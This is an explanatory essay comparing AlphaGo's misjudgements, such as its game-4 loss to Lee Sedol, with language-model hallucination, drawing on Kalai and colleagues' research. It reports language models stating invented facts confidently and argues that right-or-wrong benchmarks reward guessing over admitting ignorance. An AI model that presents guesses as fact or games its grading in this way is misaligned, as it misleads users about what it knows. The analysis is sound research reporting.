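# Do game-playing AI systems fail the way language models hallucinate?

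## How the two kinds of system produce an answer, and what counts as an error

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. A large language model is a program that writes text, and chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Both kinds of system learned from examples, and both are sometimes wrong without any outward sign of it. A chatbot can invent a title for a real person's dissertation. In the one game AlphaGo lost to Lee, it still rated its position as winning after the game had turned in Lee's favor.

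Ioannis Antonoglou, one of AlphaGo's engineers, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that systems like AlphaGo "hallucinate similarly" to language models. Whether errors that look similar also have similar causes depends on how each system turns its input into an output.

### One move in AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can play out every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo chooses a move after examining only a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo has two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers,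 and a search procedure that uses both.

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a given board position. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions outside the training set, it ranked the human's move first 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of the network by self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

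The value network estimates which player will win from a given position. Antonoglou compares it to the gut feeling by which professionals judge a position they cannot calculate to the end. Its training data also came from self-play and consisted of 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself, together with the result of that game. The team took only one position per game because, in an earlier attempt that used every position from complete human games, the network had memorised the results. Its mean squared error in that attempt was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. With the self-play positions, the two figures were 0.226 and 0.234.

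Now suppose that it is AlphaGo's turn. The program runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and steps down through possible moves and replies. This is the tree search. At every step the simulation follows the move with the largest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that went through it, and Q is the average score those simulations returned. Early on, the moves with the highest P get most of the visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus u, so the search gradually comes to depend more on Q. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value network scores it. (The 2016 version also played the game out from there with a small, fast network and averaged the two results.) The program then uses the score to update Q, and adds one to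 N, for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Researchers report the amount of search as visits per move, the number of simulations the program runs before it plays.

Silver and colleagues found that the original policy network, which imitates people, worked better in the search than its stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The search would converge on perfect play if it could run unlimited simulations, but with a limited number it depends on the networks. If the policy network gives a strong move almost no probability, the search may never try that move or evaluate the positions that follow from it.

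The 2016 paper illustrates the procedure with a move from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion. The most-visited line in AlphaGo's search included a prediction of Fan Hui's reply. He played a different move, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted one. A later program, AlphaZero, learned only from self-play, without human games.

### One answer from a language model

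A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, its network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the sampling step draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

The network first learns useful probabilities in pretraining. Engineers run the network over a huge collection of books, web pages and other text, and adjust it to lower the average of −log p(x), where x is a piece of text from the collection and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. This quantity is large when the model gives a low probability to text that a person wrote. Pretraining therefore favors true statements only to the extent that people wrote true things.

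In the later stages, called post-training, engineers turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Antonoglou points out that ChatGPT's version used an algorithm that researchers had developed partly on Atari video games.

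Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-weight model, for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. This is unsurprising given the loop just described. In ordinary text, a date usually follows a question about a birthday, so date tokens get most of the probability. If the training text contained little or nothing about this particular birthday, no single date stands out, and each run can produce a different one.

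Many newer models write out reasoning before they reply, and some look things up. They generate the reasoning in the same loop, token by token.

### What "confidence" refers to

In AlphaGo, confidence is a win probability. Training scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so an output v from the value network corresponds to a winning chance of (1 + v)/2. An output of 0.4 therefore means 70%. This figure estimates how often the improved policy network would win from this position against itself, not the result of perfect play by both sides, which would already be fixed.

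The policy network's probabilities express how likely a move is to be played, not how good it is. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token. In *The future of intelligence*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode, the company's head, Demis Hassabis, explains that this probability does not measure how confident the model is in a whole fact or statement. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens does not measure that either. A sentence of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.35, but much of the remaining 0.65 may belong to other wordings of the same claim.

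Most users see neither of these numbers, only the tone of the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. The chatbots answered with a statistical term, an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange and a group-buying scheme. All were wrong, and none included an "I don't know".

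A win probability of 70%, a token probability of 0.7 and a firm tone are not on the same scale, so they cannot be ranked by confidence. Researchers can compare how often each system is right when its own measure of confidence is high.

### Names for the errors

A confident wrong output is an error that the system presents or scores as probably right. The term applies to both kinds of system, but the test for "wrong" differs. A language model's statement is wrong if it is false, while a Go program's estimate is wrong if it disagrees with the outcome under perfect play. Nobody can compute that outcome on a full-sized board, so analysts rely on stronger programs, expert review or how the game went.

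A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model produces. This is close to how Kalai and colleagues use the term, but other writers define it differently. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a mathematical framework with no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text, so a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement that is absent from Wikipedia. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a narrower term, confabulation, applies when a model answers without enough knowledge and its answers to the same question conflict from one run to the next, as clearly happened with the three birthdays.

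The AlphaGo team calls a lasting misjudgement of a Go position a "delusion". David Silver, who led the project, describes it in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver* as a hole in the program's knowledge that persists for tens of moves. That is a good part of a game, whereas a language model's hallucination can be over in one sentence.

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In computer vision, it once referred to a useful process, adding plausible detail to a blurry picture of a face. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* traces the word's spread to errors in machine translation and then to chatbots, and collects objections to it. The computer scientist Mary Shaw calls the word's popularity "appalling" because it humanises software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher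 Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. Others suspect that companies like the metaphor because it deflects responsibility. Kalai and colleagues keep the word in their 2025 paper but note that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human hallucination. Applying the word to Go programs also risks making it seem settled that their errors have the same cause as those of language models.

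Calibration is how closely a system's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A well-calibrated system can still make errors. If a Go program reports a 70% chance of winning in each of a thousand positions and loses 300 of those games, it is calibrated.

A language model can abstain, meaning it can decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A Go program has no real equivalent, because passing counts as a move and resigning loses the game.

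### Missing abilities and unreliable ones

A capability failure occurs when the system lacks the knowledge or procedure that the task needs, so more attempts help only by giving it more chances to guess correctly. For example, someone who guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time and about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 365 independent guesses, even though they don't know the date.

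A reliability failure occurs when a system can do a task but does not do it every time under the same conditions. The summary that Sequoia Capital published with Antonoglou's interview informally calls this the "sometimes" problem, in which language models can produce amazing results but lack AlphaGo's consistency.

The phrase "under the same conditions" also matters, because a claim that a system cannot do something has to specify the model, the question and how much it could work through before answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and asked for only the number. It answered 2 or 3 every time, though the word has one D. Ten wrong answers in ten tries suggest that the model lacks the ability, but they don't prove it. Part of the difficulty is that the models take in the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters.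 DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

Calibration is a separate question, because either failure can come with high or low confidence. A model with no information about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but badly calibrated if it names one date with 95% confidence. Similarly, a model that gets a certain type of sum right nine times in ten is calibrated if it attaches 90% confidence to its answers and overconfident if it attaches 100%.

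There are three main views on whether the two kinds of error have a common cause. The first, which is close to how Silver and Antonoglou talk about AlphaGo, is that both systems' errors are gaps left by learning from limited experience. The second, from Kalai and colleagues, is that language models guess because their training and the tests developers use to judge them reward guessing over declining to answer. The third, which builds on Hassabis's remarks about language models, is that both systems go wrong when they lack an adequate check on their first answer.

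## The view that AlphaGo hallucinated too

The case for a common cause comes mainly from two people who built AlphaGo, Ioannis Antonoglou and David Silver. In an interview with Sequoia Capital in January 2025, Antonoglou said that his team had already seen in 2016 the problems that engineers now see in language models. AlphaGo found moves that nobody had thought of, but it also had blind spots, and the team could find them only by having the best human players attack it. He also says that bigger networks, more data and self-play removed the problem from Go programs. If he is right that the two kinds of error are alike and that these changes fixed Go programs, more and better training might do the same for language models.

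### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

The best-known example is from the fourth game of the match in Seoul, on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games and, playing black, was ahead again by roughly ten points, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*. It had built a large area of influence at the top of the board. Lee had collected territory elsewhere and left several stones in danger, trusting that he could rescue them later.

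With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones near the center of the board. AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that the move would be played, team member Chris Maddison said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, but its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. Demis Hassabis reported all this on Twitter, at first using words like "thought" and "realisation". He then explained that he meant only the output of the value network, NPR (2016) reported.

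Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AlphaGo began to play oddly after the collapse. It resigned after 180 moves, according to Hassabis's daily match reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). When it played these odd moves, the value network already rated the position as bad, so they were not confident wrong outputs. They probably came from AlphaGo's training goal, which was to win by any margin. That goal does not reward keeping the score close in a lost game, so the program may choose moves that look like nonsense to a human player and work only if the opponent overlooks an obvious reply.

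Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match, called move 78 "really brilliant" on the day of the game. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reported the next day that he had reviewed the game and become convinced that the move didn't work. Stronger programs have since supported his conclusion. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020), a computer review of the game, found that the Go program KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's move.

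Antonoglou says AlphaGo misinterpreted move 78 as a mistake and rated itself as winning. If Redmond and KataGo are right, move 78 was a mistake, at least against perfect play, and AlphaGo was winning when Lee played it. In that case, AlphaGo's confident wrong output came one move later, when it chose the wrong reply and its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%.

The tiny probability of move 78 also doesn't explain the wrong reply. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur with the username Uberdude inferred that AlphaGo's search would have spent few simulations on the wedge before Lee played it, so the program would have had little head start on analyzing it. But once the stone was on the board, every new simulation began from the position that included it. Another post in the thread notes that AlphaGo spent extra time on move 87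 but not on move 79. The poster doubts that more time on move 79 would have helped, because the consequences were still too unclear and too many moves away.

Forum members, including wineandgolover in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, reported that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, offered two possible explanations in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. Both had question marks on his slide. One was a horizon effect, in which the search stops before it reaches the decisive moves. In that case, the networks may be as good as anyone could expect. The other was a weakness in the value network, because its training set contained too few similar positions. The network would then misjudge positions that the search does reach, and the search would pass the wrong scores back up the tree. Only the second explanation directly supports the comparison with language models.

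The delay until move 87 fits both explanations. By then the decisive positions were eight moves closer, so the search could reach them more easily, but the board had also changed, perhaps into a kind of position that the value network judged better. Huang said that the latest version found the correct reply, and a forum member who watched the talk gathered that this was mostly the result of more training. That doesn't settle the question, because more training could fix either weakness. A better-trained value network would fill a gap in the training set, while a better-trained policy network would lead the search to the right line sooner and so fix a horizon effect too. Maddison said after the match that it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss.

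### One game in five

The loss did not surprise Silver. Before the match, each team member held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win, and he predicted 4–1. Silver told the podcast that he based this purely on data. AlphaGo seemed to play far better than any human except in about one game in five, when it developed a delusion and played far worse.

His forecast follows from arithmetic. Suppose that AlphaGo has an independent one in five chance of a delusion in each game, and that it loses when it has one and wins otherwise. The chance of exactly one loss in five games is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the chance of no losses is about 33%. A 4–1 win was therefore the most likely score.

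In an online question-and-answer session in October 2017, Silver called the delusions one of the big challenges before the match. The team was tempted to fix them by building in more knowledge of Go. After the match, Antonoglou says, they built a benchmark of AlphaGo's mistakes and tried several ways to reduce them. The most effective was to improve and scale up their existing approach. They moved to a deeper network that produced both the move probabilities and the win estimate, made it bigger and trained it on more data. The last step was AlphaZero, after which, Antonoglou says, "we didn't have any hallucinations anymore".

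In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says that the trained AlphaZero, with no special training on them, correctly judged every one of a set of 100 positions about which AlphaGo had been deluded. When the team restarted training from new random numbers, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. This suggests that the delusions were not accidents of one network, since such accidents would probably vanish or move in a new training run.

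Self-play can correct such errors because the rules decide the result of every game. A program that overrates a certain kind of position will steer towards it. If it then loses, the loss becomes a training example for that kind of position. Silver thinks that repeating this process can take a program from random play to the highest level. He tested this with AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). By his account, it beat an earlier version by 100 games to 0.

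### Why a gap in experience would go unnoticed

Neither engineer explains in detail why a Go program and a language model should fail in the same way, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. A neural network is an approximation fitted to examples. Training lowers the average error over all the examples, so rare kinds of example have little effect on the network.

Errors on rare positions add very little to the value network's average training error. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of its training positions, or 300 out of 30 million, contains a certain trap, and that the network returns 0.4 for each of them. That value means a 70% chance of winning, but the player goes on to lose, which counts as −1. The squared error for each position is 1.4², or about 2. Averaged over the whole training set, these errors add only about 0.00002 to a mean squared error of roughly 0.23. Engineers who look at the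 average would never notice the trap, and training would do very little to correct the error.

Self-play can leave gaps like this even in a very large training set, because the program's own moves determine which positions come up. If a policy network almost never plays a certain kind of wedge, few of its games will contain one, and a value network trained on those games will have little basis for evaluating the position when a human plays it.

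The network estimates the chance of winning from any position in the same way, whether its training set held thousands of similar positions or none. It doesn't output a second number for how much similar training data it had. An estimate of 50% doesn't reliably indicate an unfamiliar position either, because the network should also return 50% for a familiar position in which neither player is ahead.

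A language model fits the same description. Pretraining lowers the model's average error across all its training text, and one person's birthday barely affects that average. Yet the model can always produce a date, which looks the same whether the training text mentioned it ten thousand times or never. On this view, DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays and AlphaGo's 70% estimate in game 4 are the same kind of error, because each system gave an answer where it had learned almost nothing.

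### Two false alarms

The AlphaGo team also mistook good play for delusions. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit presses diagonally against an opposing stone, and Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line. Antonoglou remembers that the team first thought AlphaGo had made an error, or "hallucinated" as he puts it, but the move turned out to be brilliant.

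According to Google, move 37 had been just as unlikely as move 78, and the policy network's estimate that hardly any human would play either was probably correct. The search chose move 37 despite its low probability because the simulations that tried it returned good scores. A very low probability was therefore no sign of trouble, since both AlphaGo's most famous move and the move that beat it had one.

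The second false alarm lasted for most of game 5. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Ten moves later, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die. Silver says the team was convinced AlphaGo was having another delusion and realized only in the last few moves that it was winning. But Fan Hui, in *Game 5*, his commentary for DeepMind, saw none of the confusion of game 4 in the program's data. AlphaGo's win rate had barely changed when the stones died. The rate was 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

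Fan still calls the exchange foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and says that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. But a program that maximizes its chance of winning can give up points, or even a group of stones, and still win. Silver made the same point in 2017 when someone asked about AlphaGo's apparently bad moves. He questioned whether a move is really bad if it scores fewer points but leads to a sure win.

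These episodes support the claim that nothing in the program's output shows when its estimate is wrong. The value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning in both game 4, which it lost, and game 5, which it won, and the people who had built the program could not tell the two situations apart as they watched. The episodes are also a reason to be cautious about the engineers' comparison with language models. If experts can mistake a brilliant move for a hallucination, their sense that two errors look alike is not strong evidence that the errors have the same cause.

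### Whether the same symptom means the same cause

More than one defect can lead a program to give a wrong answer a high score. Silver himself traces AlphaGo's errors to the human games it started from, the nature of the search and the learning algorithm. Only some of these are gaps in experience. A program that copies a common human misjudgment may have seen thousands of examples, all of them misleading. An error in AlphaGo's search has no direct counterpart in a language model that writes its answer without searching through alternatives.

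Rarity also predicts the errors less well than the argument implies. In game 3, Lee created a double ko, an unusual pattern of repeated captures that, Silver says, no earlier Go program had handled correctly. AlphaGo handled it perfectly. But AlphaGo Zero was late to master ladders, which human beginners learn about in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones by repeatedly threatening to capture it, sometimes right across the board. Silver said in 2017 that early in training, AlphaGo Zero sometimes played ladders out across the whole board even when it already had a sophisticated understanding of everything else. Ladders are common, so they are more likely difficult because their outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Some holes in a program's knowledge may exist because the pattern is hard to learn, however often it comes up.

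The later fix is weak evidence of what caused AlphaGo's errors, because more training helps with almost any fault in a system that learns. Between the match and AlphaZero, the team also changed the type and size of the network, the amount of data and the learning algorithm, and it stopped using human games. Antonoglou gives most of the credit to scale and data. In 2017 Silver credited "using less knowledge" and relying more on reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that some of the errors came from human games.

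The 100 positions were a record of where an older program had gone wrong. AlphaZero's perfect result on them shows that it no longer made those mistakes, but a new program may make new ones in positions that nobody collected. When the podcast's host asked Silver whether correcting errors creates others, he said that it does. He added that self-improvement would still eventually lead to perfect play if the program could store every position in a table, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions and no computer could hold them all. In the 2017 session he wrote both that the team had finally erased the delusions and that "there will always be weaknesses". The second statement has held up better, since people later found ways to beat programs of AlphaZero's type.

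It's also unclear whether self-play would cure hallucination in language models. Self-play works in Go because a program can apply the rules to determine the winner automatically and without error, even in positions no human has seen. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. Antonoglou accepts much of this. He expects developers to run out of high-quality human text, and he notes that the simplest substitute, training a model on its own output, has made models collapse. He is optimistic about better methods, in which a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or the language model itself provides the feedback. But a reward model is also a learned approximation, so it could have the same gaps as the model it is supposed to correct. It would then give a false answer a good score, and training would reinforce that answer.

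Even if gaps in training cause both kinds of error, they explain AlphaGo's errors more fully than a chatbot's. AlphaGo's value network has to output a number for any position it evaluates, so a gap is enough to produce a wrong one. A language model can say it doesn't know, so a gap explains why it doesn't know someone's birthday but not why it gives a date anyway.

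## The view that language models guess because guessing is rewarded

Kalai and colleagues proposed a theory to explain why a language model gives a wrong date when it could answer "I don't know". They released it as a preprint in September 2025, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

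The theory combines two arguments. The pretraining argument is a proof that a model fitted closely to a body of text will produce some false statements, even if the text contains none. The grading argument is that these errors survive post-training because the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for declining to answer.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

A program can avoid stating falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from an error-free collection. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that pretraining pushes a language model away from such behavior. They did so by comparing writing with a task that looks easier, which is to decide whether a finished piece of text is valid or an error. They call this task Is-It-Valid.

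The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. As before, p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is the chance that a text it generates is an error. The proof assumes that the source of the training text contains no errors.

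The test items for Is-It-Valid are half valid and half not. Half come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: accept a text if p(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. The share of items that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. The main result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

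Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and the total probability those texts have in the training source.

The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If it rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. When δ is zero, the rejected texts together have the same total probability in the model as in the training source, so any probability missing from the valid texts among them must be on the errors among them. The term |V|/|E| allows for the small probability that the rejected valid texts do receive.

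The bound can be close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The classifier accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

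The bound doesn't require a model that always abstains to make errors. Such a model puts all its probability on "I don't know", so if the training source always gives a date, δ is 1 and the right-hand side falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down by a common factor would lower the average of −log p(x), the quantity that pretraining minimizes. A well-trained model should therefore have a small δ, unlike one that always abstains. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

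The proof applies only to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would also be a very poor model of ordinary text.

### Facts that appear only once

The theory's best-known consequence is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

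The share of people mentioned only once in the training text gives an estimate of how much that text left out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next sighting will be a new species. The model could have memorized the birthdays of the people mentioned once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

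In full, the bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once in the training text, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, an sr of 0.2 and a δ of zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can get its error rate down to roughly sr. In their setting, then, the share of once-seen facts is close to the best rate that any calibrated model can reach.

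The pattern fits everyday experience with chatbots, which rarely get a country's capital wrong but often invent details about obscure people. According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2026 empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination. Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicize their books and articles, so most titles should appear many times in the training text, yet language models are known for making them up. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

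### Other sources of error, and which of them exist in Go

Anything that makes Is-It-Valid harder raises err_iiv, and so raises the minimum for err. Kalai and colleagues can therefore use known causes of misclassification, such as arbitrary facts like birthdays, to explain errors in generated text.

Another cause of error is a model that cannot represent the pattern well. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK is another example, since tokens represent letters poorly.

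Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute. For example, no practical computation can recover a well-encrypted message without the key. Other questions differ too much from the training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training text and that some models get wrong. Real training text also contains falsehoods, and models repeat them.

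In Go, the rules and the current state of the game determine the result under perfect play, so a program with unlimited time could work it out even for a position it had never seen. A language model cannot work out an unfamiliar person's birthday from their name, however long it computes, because the date is arbitrary. A Go program's misjudgments are therefore not comparable to invented birthdays or dissertation titles. They are comparable to a language model's mistakes in counting the letters in a word, where the answer also follows from the information given.

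AlphaGo's original policy network is a partial exception, because it predicted human moves and the rules don't determine which of several good moves a person will choose. Some of its wrong predictions were probably unavoidable for the same reason that a language model's wrong answer about a birthday can be. The exception is only partial because failing to predict a person's move is different from misjudging the position.

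All the other causes can occur in Go. A network can be poorly suited to learning a pattern, as AlphaGo Zero's slowness to learn ladders suggests. Exact calculation is infeasible on a full-sized board. A human opponent can steer the game towards positions that are rare in self-play, and AlphaGo's human training games contained mistakes. The distinction between arbitrary and derivable facts is also less clear for a network that judges a position without search. If the result depends on one distant stone and forty exact moves, the network may find no more pattern in it than in a list of birthdays. Unlike a birthday, though, the result can still be found by search.

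### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better even when the chance is one in 365.

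A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than not answering. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). An answer given with confidence c then earns c − 3(1 − c), or 4c − 3, points on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.75. On average, a model gains 0.6 points by answering when it is 90% sure, but loses 0.6 when it is 60% sure and almost 3 when it guesses blindly at a birthday.

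Kalai and colleagues showed how much the scoring rule matters by running two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question first in its standard form and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, standard question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
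| GPT-5-mini, standard question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the standard questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. OpenAI's September 2025 summary gives somewhat different figures but the same ranking. If each error loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. A program that always abstained would score zero, which is higher than both.

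The last row of the table shows the results when GPT-5-mini was told to guess. It answered about 62% more of the questions but gained only about 6 percentage points in accuracy, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. When it could choose whether to answer, more than four in ten of its answers were right. The instruction to guess led it to make almost as many errors as o4-mini, without any change in what it had learned. Whether a model hallucinates about an obscure fact therefore depends on its policy for answering as well as on its knowledge.

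The less cautious policy would score higher on most of the tests that developers compete on. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to answers that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair answers with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer.

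### How well the incentive explains what models do

None of this proves that grading caused models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores throughout development, as they choose data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, but they did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether one guessed more. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can release a model that abstains often, even when this somewhat lowers its accuracy.

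In their Nature article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring could discourage developers from adopting a remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. In February 2026, they tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point off for each error, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

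When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers used a different version there, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Another result from the same experiment fits the grading argument less well. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A system that knew its chances of being right and was only maximizing its score would not behave like this. Either training has made the models guess out of habit, even when the rules change, or they overestimate how often they are right. The second possibility is closer to what happened to AlphaGo in game 4, and penalties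 alone would not fix it.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. So a model could learn to follow stated penalties in tests and still guess in ordinary conversations.

### "Shameless guesses"

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more informal version of the idea in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison", or make up an essay about him, since any chance of a point is better than none. Most students don't, because being caught would be embarrassing. Language models have no such embarrassment, so Alexander sets out to explain why they sometimes admit ignorance. He says companies train them to do so after pretraining.

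Alexander says that pretraining rewards guessing and that wrong guesses go unpunished there. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten correctly objected that pretraining does penalize wrong guesses. A model's probabilities add up to one, so giving more probability to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one, which raises the training loss, −log p(x). The model also doesn't commit to a single guess during pretraining, because an answer is picked only at the sampling step. The reward for guessing over abstaining that Kalai and colleagues describe comes later, from grading answers as simply right or wrong.

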